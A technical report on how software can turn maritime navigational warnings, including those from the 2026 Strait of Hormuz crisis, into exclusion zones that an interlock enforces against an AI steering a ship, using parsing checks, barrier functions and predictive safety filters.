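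The IMO designates areas to be avoided where the water is dangerous or where ships could harm places such as reefs. Some apply only to certain kinds of ship, such as tankers above a given size. The areas are usually permanent and marked on the chart, so ships do not normally learn of them from radio warnings. An interlock can load them before departure, together with the ship's type and tonnage.

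The law on wartime zones is the least settled. *The Closure of the Strait of Hormuz by Iran* (Deligiannis-Virvos, 2026) describes limited state practice, with American support, in favour of letting a warring state set up a zone to reduce merchant traffic. The state must give proper notice, enforce the zone well enough to serve its purpose, and balance its military need against the effect on neutral shipping. Ships' officers can check whether proper notice was given, but they can hardly judge whether the state has struck that balance, and software certainly can't.

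### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The events in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, tested almost all of these categories at once. They began with an ordinary warning. Steamship Mutual's *NAVAREA Warning* (2026), a notice from a ship insurer, reported that Iran would hold live firing exercises on 1 and 2 February between 02:30 and 20:30 UTC. The zone was much larger than in earlier years and cut across the traffic separation scheme, the one-way lanes that ships use in the strait. Steamship Mutual advised crews to be more vigilant and keep a continuous lookout. An interlock that blocked every broadcast firing area would have kept the example ship out of those lanes for 18 hours a day, even though the law does not allow a coastal state to suspend passage through the strait.

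On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and ships in the Gulf began to hear over short-range voice radio (VHF) that the Strait of Hormuz was closed. Argus' *Mideast Gulf ships receive Hormuz 'ban' message* (2026) quotes an unverified transmission: "From now on the strait of Hormuz is banned for all ships". Reuters' *Iran tells ships passage through Strait of Hormuz 'not allowed'* (2026) cites an official of the European Union's naval mission who attributed the messages to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

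UKMTO (2026), the British office that passes security information to merchant ships, advised the same day that such broadcasts were not legally binding unless the closure was implemented and enforced under a proper legal framework. That evening JMIC (2026), the Joint Maritime Information Center, checked the official channels and found no NAVAREA warning of a closure, no safety broadcast suspending passage and no notice to mariners with the coordinates of a zone. An interlock connected to all three channels would therefore have treated the strait as open.

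Transit was legal but not safe. JMIC rated the threat as "significant" on 28 February. JMIC's *Update 002* (2026) raised the rating to "critical" and reported that two projectiles had struck the tanker Stena Imperative in port in Bahrain on 2 March. A day later MSCIO (2026), the EU's maritime security centre for the region, advised that transit "remains legally permissible" but that ships attempting it might face hostile action.

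### Was the closure lawful?

Lawyers disagree about which right of passage ships have in the Strait of Hormuz. Chatham House's *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (2026) explains that the strait is 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, so the territorial seas of Iran and Oman cover it completely. In such straits UNCLOS gives ships a right of transit passage, which leaves the coastal state less room to interfere than innocent passage does. But Iran, the United States and Israel have not joined UNCLOS. Just Security's *Legal and Operational Issues in the Strait of Hormuz* argues that transit passage binds Iran anyway, because it is widely regarded as customary law. Deligiannis-Virvos finds that its customary status is contested, and adds that Iran can claim to have objected consistently since the negotiations on the convention. If that claim holds, ships have only a right of innocent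 passage, though the coastal state cannot suspend it.

Iran may not shut out neutral shipping on either view, so the answer is the same for most ships. The difference between the two rights affects how Iran may treat individual ships, since it could act against passage that is not innocent. Deligiannis-Virvos also concludes that the law of naval warfare lets Iran close the strait to American and Israeli vessels. The strait can therefore be lawfully closed to some ships and open to others, so an interlock would need to store the ship's flag as well as the boundary.

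Governments were less united than the lawyers. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee condemned Iran's actions on 21 May by 59 votes to 2, with 33 abstentions. Oman, which lies across the strait from Iran, abstained, as did China and Liberia. A large part of the world's merchant fleet flies Liberia's flag. The resolution refers to an earlier condemnation of the "purported closure" and states that 38 merchant ships were attacked and at least 11 seafarers killed.

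### Dangers without a boundary

Mines made the problem worse. Reuters (2026) reported in April that the US Navy had described the mine threat in the traffic lanes as "not fully understood" and advised ships to consider avoiding the lanes. According to Just Security, the boats that laid the mines appear to have worked in the dark without mapping them, and some mines drifted, so not even Iran knew the full extent of the danger. Nobody could have drawn a correct boundary, so an interlock would have needed a large zone with a note that its edges were guesses.

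UKMTO (2026) reported that the restrictions that began on 13 April applied to ships of any flag engaging with Iranian ports, oil terminals or coastal facilities. Whether a ship breaches them depends on where it is going. A ship bound for Dubai and one bound for an Iranian port could be side by side on the same course, and a check on position alone would either stop both or pass both, although only one would be in breach. By 29 May, JMIC (2026) was advising masters to consider complying with the blockading forces' directions, which may arrive by voice and contain no coordinates.

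Advice to keep away from warships is just as hard to program. MSCIO (2026) recommended on the first day of the war that ships "maximize distance from naval forces". An interlock needs a specific distance, and one that suits the open Gulf of Oman may be impossible to keep in a lane a few miles wide.

The dispute was still unresolved on 1 December, according to *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*, from International Business Times. Iran required permits and treated ships without one as fair targets, while the United States described its escorted lanes as open and safe. Accepting an escort for protection from missiles could weaken a ship's legal protection. Deligiannis-Virvos points out that a merchant ship, even a neutral one, may be attacked if it sails in convoy under enemy warships.

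Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today* (2026) gives enough figures for a rough estimate of the danger. JMIC counted 17 tankers struck between 1 and 26 November, and US-assisted crossings ran at 32 to 38 a day in the second half of that period. If about 35 ships a day crossed throughout, roughly one tanker was struck for every fifty crossings. Uncounted crossings would lower that rate, but it would have to be far lower before an AI should decide on its own whether to cross.

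An interlock therefore needs to store a zone's legal status separately from its danger. Legal status affects which ships the zone binds and what the master may decide, but the interlock should keep the AI out of a dangerous zone whether or not whoever declared it had the right to. On 28 February the official channels carried no zone, and an interlock that obeyed the VHF calls would have let anyone with a radio stop the ship. The master or the company's security officer should be able to enter a zone by hand, with its source and an expiry time, and the interlock should enforce it against the AI like any other zone.

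## How is a warning turned into a boundary a computer can enforce?

A broadcast warning reaches the ship as a few lines of abbreviated English. Before an interlock can enforce it, software has to turn those lines into an outline on the chart, the hours when it applies and the kind of restriction. An officer can work these out by hand with little effort, but a program can get any of them wrong.

### One invented message, field by field

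IHO's *S-124 Training Manual for NAVAREA Coordinators* (2019) divides the text of a warning into eight standard elements: series identifier, general area, locality, chart number, key subject, position, amplifying remarks and cancellation details. The invented NAVTEX message below contains all eight.

```
ZCZC KA42
021150 UTC JUN 26
EXAMPLE COASTAL WARNING 118/26
NORTH ATLANTIC. EXAMPLE BANK. CHART 0000.
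GUNNERY EXERCISES DAILY 03 TO 05 JUN
0900 TO 1500 UTC IN AREA BOUNDED BY
60-06.0N 010-20.0W
60-06.0N 010-00.0W
60-00.0N 010-00.0W
60-00.0N 010-20.0W
VESSELS REQUESTED TO KEEP 2 MILES CLEAR.
CANCEL THIS MESSAGE 051600 UTC JUN 26.
NNNN
```

The identifier is 118/26, together with the name of the series. The program should use the broadcast code, KA42, only to recognise repeats.

The corners need a change of units. NAVTEX positions are in degrees and minutes, while most software works in decimal degrees, with south and west negative:

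decimal degrees = degrees + minutes / 60

In decimal degrees, 60-06.0N becomes 60.1 and 010-20.0W becomes −10.3333333. Seven decimal places suggest an accuracy of about a centimetre, but the message gives positions only to a tenth of a minute, which is 185 m of latitude. The record should therefore include the original precision.

One minute of latitude is one nautical mile. A minute of longitude shrinks towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude, and at 60° north it is half a nautical mile. The zone is therefore 10 nautical miles from west to east and 6 nautical miles from south to north, an area of 60 square nautical miles.

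The times describe three six-hour periods, 18 hours in all. A program that treats the first and last times as the start and end of a single period would close the area for 54 hours.

The word "requested" suggests that the restriction is advisory, but wording alone is weak evidence, so the program also has to compare the area's outline with the limit of the territorial sea. This area is far from land, so a foreign ship may enter, though the warning discourages it.

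The clearance of 2 miles belongs in its own field, so that anybody can still compare the stored corners with the text. It matters a good deal. Widening a zone of area A and perimeter P by a distance d on all sides gives an area of

A + P × d + π × d² = 60 + 32 × 2 + π × 2² ≈ 137 square miles.

A parser that skipped that sentence would leave out more than half of the water the range asked ships to avoid. The interlock's own safety margin is a separate distance.

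| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Example Coastal Warning, number 118, year 2026 |
| Broadcast code | KA42 |
| Hazard | Gunnery |
| Corners, in order | 60.1000000, −10.3333333; 60.1000000, −10.0000000; 60.0000000, −10.0000000; 60.0000000, −10.3333333 |
| Precision of corners | 0.1 minute |
| Closed periods (UTC) | 3, 4 and 5 June 2026, 09:00 to 15:00 each day |
| Restriction | Entry discouraged, all ships |
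| Requested clearance | 2 nautical miles (3,704 m) |
| Delete after | 5 June 2026, 16:00 UTC |
| Original text | Whole message, with any reception errors |
| Checks | Not yet complete |

### How the conversion goes wrong

A single wrong digit can move a corner by anything from a ship's length to a whole sea.

| Digit that is wrong by one | Shift in latitude | Shift in longitude at 60° north |
|---|---|---|
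| Tens of degrees | 600 miles | 300 miles |
| Degrees | 60 miles | 30 miles |
| Tens of minutes | 10 miles | 5 miles |
| Minutes | 1 mile | 0.5 miles |
| Tenths of a minute | 0.1 miles | 0.05 miles |

Large coordinate errors are easy to catch because they make the outline absurd, so the dangerous errors are those of a few miles. If the north-east corner reads 60-01.0N instead of 60-06.0N, the northern side slopes and the area loses 25 of its 60 square miles, but it still looks like a firing area. A typing mistake ashore is a more likely cause than radio noise. Every valid NAVTEX character has the same number of ones among its seven bits, so the receiver detects most characters damaged by noise and prints an asterisk instead. It can't detect a mistyped digit this way, because the wrong digit is also a valid character.

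Listing the corners in the wrong order causes a different problem. If somebody swaps the last two lines of the position list, the program draws the northern side, a diagonal, the southern side and another diagonal. The resulting bow tie covers only 30 square miles, with gaps facing west and east. The example ship, heading due east along the middle of the zone, could travel 5 miles into it before reaching the stored outline.

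The standard formula for the area of a polygon helps here. With the corners as x miles east and y miles north of a fixed point, and the first corner repeated at the end of the list,

area = ½ × Σ (xᵢ × yᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁ × yᵢ).

The correct order gives −60, and the minus sign means the corners run clockwise. The swapped order gives 0 because the two halves of the bow tie cancel out. Other wrong orders can produce an outline that crosses itself but has a nonzero area, so the program should also check whether any two sides that don't share a corner cross. If the true outline has no dents, this test catches every wrong order. It can miss a wrong order for an L-shaped zone, because the same corners can form several outlines that don't cross themselves.

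The sides can also be ambiguous, because each could be a line of constant compass course or the shortest line over the globe. The two differ by only about 12 m along the northern side of this zone, but by more than 10 km on a side 300 miles long at the same latitude.

Time errors happen too often because firing ranges work in local time and warnings are in UTC. Iran's February firing notice covered 02:30 to 20:30 UTC, which is 06:00 to midnight in Iran. If the notice had mislabeled the local times as UTC, an interlock would have let ships into the zone for the first three and a half hours of firing, long enough for the example ship to travel 49 miles.

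Some hazards have no fixed outline. A drifting barge needs a circle that grows, with radius

r = r₀ + s × t,

where r₀ is the uncertainty of the last report, s the greatest likely drift speed and t the time since the report. With an uncertainty of 1 mile and a drift of 1.5 knots, the radius is 7 miles after four hours and 37 miles after a day. By then the circle covers about 4,300 square miles and is nearly useless, so the interlock should ask for a new position well before that.

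Other warnings describe a place in words, such as "in the vicinity of" a sawmill or a headland. Because no formula converts "vicinity" into metres, somebody has to choose a radius for such phrases in advance, and the record should mark the resulting boundary as a guess.

If a cancellation is missed, the zone stays on the chart after the danger has gone. The ship then makes needless detours, and the crew may get into the habit of overriding zones. The weekly list of warnings in force can reveal the problem, but a warning missing from the list is only a reason to ask the coordinator, not to delete the zone. The IHO applies a similar rule to its own digital format, forbidding producers from using the list to cancel a valid warning.

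### Sending the boundary as data

That format is S-124, part of the S-100 family of chart standards. The authority ashore sends the outline itself, which avoids many parsing errors, and the ship's electronic chart can draw it as a layer. IHO's *S-124 Navigational Warnings* (2023) sets out the first edition of the data model, in which each dataset contains one warning or one list of warnings in force.

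Every dataset has a preamble, which includes the identifier, the general type of warning and, if the warning should expire automatically, a cancellation date. One or more "parts" describe the hazard, each located by a point, a line or a surface. A separate feature can mark affected water further away. For a broken lighthouse, the part marks the lighthouse and the separate feature marks the area from which ships would normally see its light. References link the dataset to earlier warnings, usually to cancel them.

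For the gunnery message, the preamble would contain the number 118/26 and the cancellation date. A single part would contain the four corners and a date range with daily start and end times. The IHO requires all times to be in UTC and positions to use the same coordinate system as satellite navigation. Outer boundaries must run clockwise without crossing themselves, and each side must follow a constant compass course. Producers must also run validation checks before releasing a dataset.

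Some of the message would still be text. The first edition has no numerical field for a clearance, so the 2 miles would go into a free-text remark unless the producer also drew the wider area. If the area is very large or complicated, a part of the message may also have a written description instead of geometry. IHO's *Proposal on Adding an Appendix for Enumeration Codes and Definitions List* (2024) reports that the format has 41 coded values for restrictions and 299 for detailed hazard types, and argues that the codes need written definitions because their names are so short. An interlock needs unambiguous codes to distinguish "prohibited" from "discouraged".

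Digital signatures let a ship detect forged or damaged data. The authority uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the dataset, and the ship checks it with a matching public key. The check fails if 60-06 becomes 60-01 in transit. It can't catch a mistake the authority made before signing, such as typing 60-01 in the first place, so the geometry still needs testing. The UK Hydrographic Office (UKHO) notes in its *United Kingdom S-124 Progress Update* (2024) that all S-124 data will need signatures. IHO member states get the certificates free, according to the IHO's *18th Hydrographic Services and Standards Committee* (2026).

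Standards can contain mistakes too. IHO adopted the second edition, the first for operational use, on 24 July 2025. IHO (2025) records that Australia and Canada found the wrong version number in its schema, the file that software uses to check a dataset's structure. Canada also found that the schema allowed only one item of descriptive information where the data model allowed several. IHO corrected both faults, but a ship's software might have rejected valid warnings if it used the faulty schema.

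### Who issues S-124 warnings

Chart displays are further along than the warnings they are supposed to show. Ships may use S-100 displays from 1 January 2026, according to IHO's *Major Milestone Achieved in Transition to Smart Navigation*, and all new systems must comply after 1 January 2029, according to Marine Technology News. In May 2026, IHO's standards committee decided that these displays must support S-124, the standard for navigational warnings, though some functions for handling warnings on screen are optional for now.

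Canada publishes S-124 warnings for a trial zone, but the page for the Canadian Coast Guard's *S-124 trial data set* says nobody should treat them as official. Finland planned to launch a service called Vilkku in early 2026 and keep NAVTEX and voice radio running beside it for an extended period, according to Traficom's *A new era in navigation is approaching*. UKHO was aiming for January 2026. It is unclear how many states have moved from trials to an official service. One respondent to IHO's *S-124 Draft Impact Study* (2024) expected to miss IHO's 2026 deadline but to have S-124 warnings by 2030, and named a lack of production software as an obstacle.

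IHO (2026) reports that its warning-service subcommittee wants 40% of NAVAREAs, about eight of the 21, to have S-124 by 2028, 70% by 2030 and all of them by 2032. The targets for NAVTEX and coastal satellite warnings are a year later at each stage, so a ship delivered in 2027 could need to read text warnings until at least 2033.

The datasets may also be too large to send by NAVTEX. UKHO's review of the first edition mentions a dataset size of 50 kilobytes, which would take about two hours to send at NAVTEX's seven characters a second, and each station has ten minutes. The subcommittee prefers an online service, which requires an internet connection on board. It also considered ending the lists of warnings in force but could not agree. An online service might make the lists unnecessary, since a ship could check online whether warning 118 is still valid, but without them a ship that relies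 on NAVTEX would lose its main way of finding missed messages.

### Reading the text with a language model

Until S-124 is in use everywhere, software has to read warnings written in English. The traditional tool is a regular expression, a fixed pattern such as "two digits, a hyphen, two digits, a point, one digit, N or S". It works well on coordinates in a standard format but fails when an officer writes "12 miles north-west of the lighthouse". A language model can handle unfamiliar phrasing, so Marine AI, a maritime software company in Plymouth, is trying one.

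Marine AI and UKHO started an eight-month project in October 2025 (Dharma, 2025). Ship Management International's *World-first project launched in Plymouth to teach autonomous vessels to ‘read’* describes Marine AI's plan to fine-tune its language model on UKHO's radio navigation warnings and Sailing Directions, which are books describing coasts and ports. The model's structured output would go to GuardianAI, the company's control software for uncrewed vessels. The partners planned simulations and a demonstration on the water at Plymouth in spring 2026, using the vessel Oceanus12. Both articles date from the launch, so they contain no trial results, and the announcement includes no target for how many warnings the model must read correctly.

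The stated aim is for vessels to respond immediately, without waiting for a human to interpret the warning. That is reasonable when the response is to close an area, but much riskier when the model marks a zone as ended or smaller, because an error then removes protection.

Results on similar text are somewhat encouraging. *SeaAlert* (2026) compared how well regular expressions and GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, extracted fields such as the vessel's name, call sign, position and number of people on board from noisy transcripts of maritime distress calls. The language model did better overall, especially on codes that mix letters and digits and on free descriptions of the incident, but regular expressions remained usable for some of the more stable fields. These results are an imperfect guide to NAVTEX because the noise came from speech recognition and stronger models have appeared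 since. NAVTEX warnings also have a more regular layout than spoken distress calls, so the gap between the two methods would probably be smaller.

Aviation has a closer equivalent in NOTAMs, the notices that tell pilots about closed airspace and other hazards. *Knots* (2025) provides a large set of expert-annotated NOTAMs for research on parsing them with language models. Shipping could build a similar dataset with fairly little work. Whenever a state issues the same warning as text and in the machine-readable S-124 format, a parser can be tested by running it on the text and comparing its output with the S-124 version.

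How a parser fails matters as much as how often. A regular expression applied to "60-0\*.0N" finds no match and returns nothing. A language model may replace the asterisk with a 6 because the neighbouring corner is at 60-06.0N. Such guesses will often be right, which makes the guessing hard to detect. The designer should tell the model to leave damaged fields empty and then check that every number in its output appears in the original message.

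### A procedure for checking the record

Neither method is good enough alone, but they fail differently, so an interlock can use each to check the other.

1. Two programs parse the message separately, one with fixed patterns and one with a language model, and a third compares their records field by field.
2. Simple geometry tests look for missing corners, crossing sides, an area of nearly zero or an implausibly large one, and a closed period that ends before it begins.
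3. The software compares the outline with the chart and with the rest of the message. The zone should be near the named locality and within the waters that the issuing authority covers. If the chart already shows a permanent firing area there, the two outlines should roughly agree.
4. Any disagreement goes to a person, who sees the original text and both outlines on one chart.

Invented error rates can illustrate the benefit of the first step. Suppose the pattern parser misreads 2% of messages and the language model 3%, independently. Both are then wrong in 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of cases, or about one message in 1,700, and a misreading goes unnoticed only if both make the same mistake. A person has to check the roughly 49 messages in every thousand on which the parsers disagree. This comparison can't catch errors in the message itself. If the coordinator typed the wrong latitude, both parsers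 will extract that latitude and agree.

Two of IHO's own examples show why the third step matters. In IHO's draft *S-124 Data Capture and Encoding Guide* (2023), an example about a missing buoy names Northern Ireland but gives a position off Land's End, more than 200 miles to the south. An example in the S-124 specification describes dredging from "Saturday, February 2 to Monday, February 5", but that Monday would be the 4th. These errors are harmless in teaching material, but in a live warning the first might put a zone in the wrong sea and the second might open one a day early. Both parsers would produce the same numbers, but a check of the place name or the weekday would catch the errors.

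UKHO plans to produce the text and the S-124 dataset from one source, but it still thinks someone ashore will probably also have to do a final manual check that the two match. A ship that receives both can repeat the comparison on board.

The ship cannot wait for a person to settle a disagreement between the two parsers before it acts. Until someone settles it, the interlock should close all the water inside either outline. For example, if one parser puts the zone's north-east corner at 60-06.0N and the other at 60-01.0N, the larger zone applies. A change that reduces protection, such as a cancellation or a smaller outline, should take effect only after it passes every check.

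### When the message cannot be read

Some messages will be unreadable to both parsers, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether the ship should then treat the area as closed or as open with an alert.

The case for closing rests on unequal costs. A detour costs fuel and perhaps an hour, while a shell or a wreck can cost lives. If p is the probability that the damaged message describes a danger on the ship's route, H the harm from entering and c the cost of staying out, closing is better when

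p × H > c.

If p is 1% and a detour costs $1,000, closing the area is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds $100,000, as it does for almost any serious accident.

The argument for leaving the area open is that c can be enormous. If the whole position list is missing, the only area left to close is the station's entire service area. A circle with a radius of 250 miles covers almost 200,000 square miles, and the ship is already inside it. A rule that stopped the ship after every such message would leave it drifting in traffic whenever a thunderstorm garbled the list. It would also let an attacker with a transmitter stop the ship easily, since NAVTEX text carries no signature and sending nonsense takes no skill.

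Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of damage. Suppose the north-east corner in the gunnery message arrives as 60-0\*.0N. The missing digit can be anything from 0 to 9, so the interlock can cover every possibility by drawing the corner at 60-09.0N. This adds 15 square miles to a zone of 60, which is a minor restriction. If all the minutes are missing, the same method adds about 270 square miles, which is a nuisance in the open sea and may be unacceptable in a strait.

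The interlock should therefore, by default, close the largest area consistent with what survived of the message, as long as the ship can still get round it safely, and alert the master at the same time. If the dates are missing, the closure should start immediately. If no usable position survived, or if the closure would leave the ship no safe way through, the interlock should leave the water open, alert the master, and look for the message in the next broadcast, through another station or by satellite. An S-124 dataset that fails its signature check is easier to handle, because a ship with an internet connection can request it again immediately.

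Leaving the water open depends on somebody answering the alert. If the ship has no crew and nobody on shore replies, an unread warning means the AI has no complete record of which water is closed. The designer should limit how long this can last, perhaps to the four hours until the station's next broadcast slot, after which the ship slows down or enters its fallback state.

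## How does an interlock keep the ship out of a zone?

Once the boundary is in the computer, the simplest check compares it with the planned route. The software tests whether each leg crosses the zone and, if so, works out when the ship would be inside.

The crossing test needs only flat coordinates, x miles east and y miles north of a fixed point. A leg from A to B crosses the edge from C to D if C and D lie on opposite sides of the line through A and B, and A and B lie on opposite sides of the line through C and D. The sign of

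(x_B − x_A) × (y_C − y_A) − (y_B − y_A) × (x_C − x_A)

shows where C lies: positive means left of the leg and negative means right.

The gunnery zone in the invented warning is 10 miles from west to east and 6 from south to north. With coordinates measured in miles from its south-west corner, the example ship starts 10 miles west of the zone and steers due east through the middle, from (−10, 3) to (20, 3). The formula gives −90 for the south-west corner and +90 for the north-west corner, so the ship's line passes between them. A leg that lies wholly inside the zone crosses no edge, so the program must also test whether the leg starts inside.

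Whether the crossing matters depends on its timing. If the ship starts at 07:30 UTC and makes 14 knots, it enters the zone at 08:13 and leaves at 08:56, four minutes before firing starts at 09:00. At 13 knots, it doesn't leave until 09:02. The firing range also asked ships to stay 2 miles clear, and even at 14 knots the ship isn't 2 miles past the zone until 09:04. The check should therefore widen the zone's outline by 2 miles and test a range of likely speeds.

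Officers already have an automatic version of this check in the electronic chart display. IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022) call for a graphical indication when somebody plans a route too close to certain kinds of area. During the voyage, the display should also alert the officer if the ship will soon pass too close to one. The list includes military practice areas, areas to be avoided and areas that the user defines, so an officer can draw a zone from a NAVTEX message and get alerts about it. (The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, in *Small Vessel ECS Performance Standard*, cites the resolution "as amended", so details may have changed since 2022.)

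The officer sets how far ahead the display checks and how close the ship can get to a hazard or area before it triggers an alert. If the water ahead is too shallow, the display gives an alarm, the highest-priority alert. For each category of area, the officer can choose a warning, a caution or only a visual indication, or can deselect the category. If the officer deselects one, the screen must permanently show that something is deselected.

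These alerts only warn, so they cannot stop an AI that is steering. An interlock could still get boundaries from the chart display, although IMO does not require the display to pass chart data to other equipment.

### Why checking the position is too late

A route check works only if the ship follows the route. The AI may propose a course that leaves it, so the interlock also has to check where the ship is heading now. It has to react before the ship's position reaches the boundary, because by then a large ship can no longer stay out.

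Suppose the example ship is heading straight for the boundary at 14 knots, and the interlock takes 30 seconds to detect the problem and order the rudder hard over. The turn takes about 120 seconds, during which a one-knot current pushes the ship towards the zone.

| Cause | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the rudder order | 30 s × 7.2 m/s | 216 m |
| Advance in the turn | 4.5 ship lengths | 675 m |
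| Current | 120 s × 0.51 m/s | 62 m |
| Error in the measured position | assumed | 50 m |
| Total | | 1,003 m |

An interlock that reacted only at the boundary would let the ship travel about 950 m into the zone. If this were the 500 m safety zone around an oil platform and the ship were heading for the platform, it would be only 284 m from the platform when its rudder began to move, and would almost certainly hit it.

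Adding the four figures assumes that everything goes wrong at once. Treating the current and the position error as independent random errors would reduce the total by only 32 m, because most of the distance comes from the turn itself. Slowing down hardly reduces the margin either. A ship's turning circle at half speed is about the same size, and the current has twice as long to act, so the margin at 7 knots is still about 956 m. Slowing down does give people more time to decide.

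The angle of approach matters much more. As an approximation, treat the turn as 300 m straight ahead followed by an arc with a radius of 375 m, which reproduces the example ship's advance and tactical diameter. If the course makes an angle θ with the boundary, the ship needs

516 × sin θ + 375 × (1 − cos θ) + 112 metres.

The 516 m covers the distance travelled during the delay and the straight part of the turn, and the 112 m allows for current and position error. A head-on approach (90°) needs a margin of 1,003 m, an approach at 30° needs 420 m, and a ship sailing parallel to the boundary needs only 112 m. The 300 m margin in the earlier detour example is therefore reasonable, as long as the interlock stops the AI from turning towards the zone. A fixed margin of 1,003 m would push the ship much further off its route than necessary.

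### Limiting the closing speed

A control barrier function avoids a sudden reaction at a fixed line by restricting the ship gradually as it gets closer. Let h be the distance the ship still has before it reaches the margin, in this case its distance from the zone minus 1,003 m. The interlock then enforces

dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

which means that the closing speed may not exceed a constant, α, times the remaining distance. If α is 0.01 per second, a ship heading straight for the zone at 7.2 m/s meets the limit when h is 7.2 / 0.01 = 720 m. That is 1,723 m from the zone itself. From there the ship has to slow down or turn.

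| Distance outside the margin | Permitted closing speed | Turn needed at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 720 m | 7.2 m/s | None |
| 540 m | 5.4 m/s | 41° |
| 360 m | 3.6 m/s | 60° |
| 180 m | 1.8 m/s | 76° |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 90°, parallel to the boundary |

Even if the AI always uses the whole allowance, the ship never crosses the margin. The remaining distance shrinks as

h = 720 × e^(−0.01 × t),

so it is 265 m after 100 seconds and 36 m after five minutes, but it never reaches zero.

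The filter makes the smallest safe change to the AI's proposal, u_AI, by choosing the command u that minimises (u − u_AI)² under the constraint above. For suitable models of the vessel, the constraint is linear, so computers can solve the problem quickly and reliably. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the same method to an F-16 jet and cites earlier work that used it to geofence racing drones, which is very similar to keeping a ship out of a zone.

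The simple rule assumes that the ship responds at once, but a 150 m ship does not. After the rudder order, the example ship runs almost straight ahead for about 300 m. It is then 420 m outside the margin and still closing at 7.2 m/s, although the rule permits only 4.2 m/s. A hard turn begun 720 m outside the margin still finishes 45 m outside it. With the 30-second delay, the turn finishes 171 m inside the margin but still 832 m from the zone, so the margin covers the error in the rule. A designer who builds the turning behaviour into the rule could use a smaller margin, perhaps the 328 m needed to cover the delay, the current and the position error.

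The choice of α also depends on the ship. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of 1 per second for small uncrewed craft travelling at 1 to 2 m/s. With that value, the example ship could run at full speed until it was about 7 m from its margin before the filter intervened.

The rule also can't be used to determine which rudder angle is safe at a given moment, because the closing speed depends on the ship's speed and heading, and the rudder changes the heading only after a delay. A filter that checks course orders avoids this problem. Paine and colleagues filter thrust and rudder directly, and solve it by measuring distances from an imaginary point 2 m ahead of the vessel's pivot point. In their model, the rudder moves this point sideways immediately.

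Barrier functions also assume that the boundary doesn't appear suddenly, but a firing range's boundary does when its firing hours begin. The gunnery zone closes to ships at 09:00, and a ship in the middle of it at that moment is 3 miles inside. It must travel 5 miles to leave the zone and reach the requested clearance, which takes 21 minutes at 14 knots. The interlock should therefore stop the AI from entering when there is too little time left to get out again. For this zone, a simple rule would be to close it about 25 minutes early, which leaves a few minutes for the turn.

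### Searching for a safe way out

A predictive safety filter uses a model of the ship to look ahead. At each step it solves the problem

minimise ‖u₀ − u_AI‖²

over a series of commands u₀, u₁, … and predicted states x₀, x₁, …, x_N, subject to four conditions:

- each state follows from the one before according to the ship model, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ);
- every state is outside the zone and its margin;
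- every command is within what the rudder and engine can deliver (the engine limits of the next section would enter here);
- the final state, x_N, is in a terminal safe set.

The ship carries out only the first command, u₀, and the filter then solves the problem again from the new position. The other commands confirm that the ship can continue safely after u₀. If the AI's proposed command can be the first step of a safe trajectory, the filter passes it unchanged, even if the AI does not plan to follow the rest of that trajectory.

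The terminal safe set covers what happens after the prediction ends. It contains only states from which the ship can stay safe indefinitely by steering in a known way. Without this set, the filter might accept a trajectory that is safe for two minutes but ends 50 m from the zone at full speed. For the example ship, the set could contain every state from which the ship can keep turning in a circle about 750 m across without entering the zone. Stopped states would be a poor choice because a stopped ship drifts.

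*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (Vaaler, Husa and colleagues, 2023) presents such a filter, designed for a simulated model ship. The filter looks 25 seconds ahead in 50 half-second steps. The model is a 1:70 replica of a supply ship, and times in ship models scale with the square root of length, so 25 seconds for the model corresponds to about 3.5 minutes for the full-size ship. A filter that looked only 25 seconds ahead on the example ship would cover 180 m, less than the ship travels before it starts to turn properly.

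Which change counts as "smallest" also depends on how someone chooses to weigh a change of course against a change of speed. At 360 m outside its margin, the example ship could satisfy the barrier rule by turning 60° or by halving its speed. Vaaler and colleagues gave changes in thrust a hundred times the weight of changes in turning force, so that the ship would usually steer round a hazard instead of slowing down. In a busy lane, a large turn could be more dangerous than slowing down, and whether it is lawful depends on the collision regulations.

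A predictive filter intervenes less often than a barrier function, but later. In simulations by Vaaler and colleagues, the filter did not override the learned controller until the last step before a collision became unavoidable, so the ship came very close to obstacles before it turned. An officer would probably take over before the filter acted. A larger safety distance makes the filter act earlier, but also closes more water to the ship.

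### Computing everywhere the ship could be

Reachability analysis replaces the single predicted trajectory with a set, R(t), of every position the ship could have at time t given all the uncertainties. A command is safe if R(t) never touches the zone during the period being checked and the ship can still avoid the zone afterwards.

For example, suppose the measured position may be wrong by 50 m and a current of up to one knot may flow in any direction. If the ship holds a steady course, R(t) is a circle round the predicted position with a radius of

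50 + 0.51 × t metres.

The radius is 112 m after two minutes and about 360 m after ten minutes. The two-minute figure matches the allowance in the margin calculation. The interlock compares this growing circle with the zone, so the current is already included and needs no separate margin.

The analysis can also run backwards, starting from the zone and finding every state from which the ship will enter it no matter what the ship does. With the approximate turn used above, and ignoring delay, current and position error, the point of no return is 675 m from a wide zone for a head-on approach, 447 m for an approach at 60° and 200 m for one at 30°. A computer ashore can calculate these limits in advance, so the interlock only has to look them up, which makes it simple to inspect and very fast.

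The difficulty is the size of the table. Position and heading take three numbers, and with 50 values for each, the table has 125,000 entries. A better model adds forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, which increases the table to more than 15 billion entries. Designers therefore have to simplify the model, but the guarantee no longer holds if the simplified model leaves out movements the ship can make.

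In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work that used reachability analysis to sort a vessel's possible actions into safe and unsafe ones, so that a learned controller could choose only from the safe ones. For their own traffic simulator, they preferred a method without guarantees, partly because it needs less computation and partly because it doesn't require a model of how the surroundings move. Most exclusion zones don't move, so needing such a model is less of a drawback, which makes reachability analysis more attractive for zones than for traffic.

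### What the experiments found

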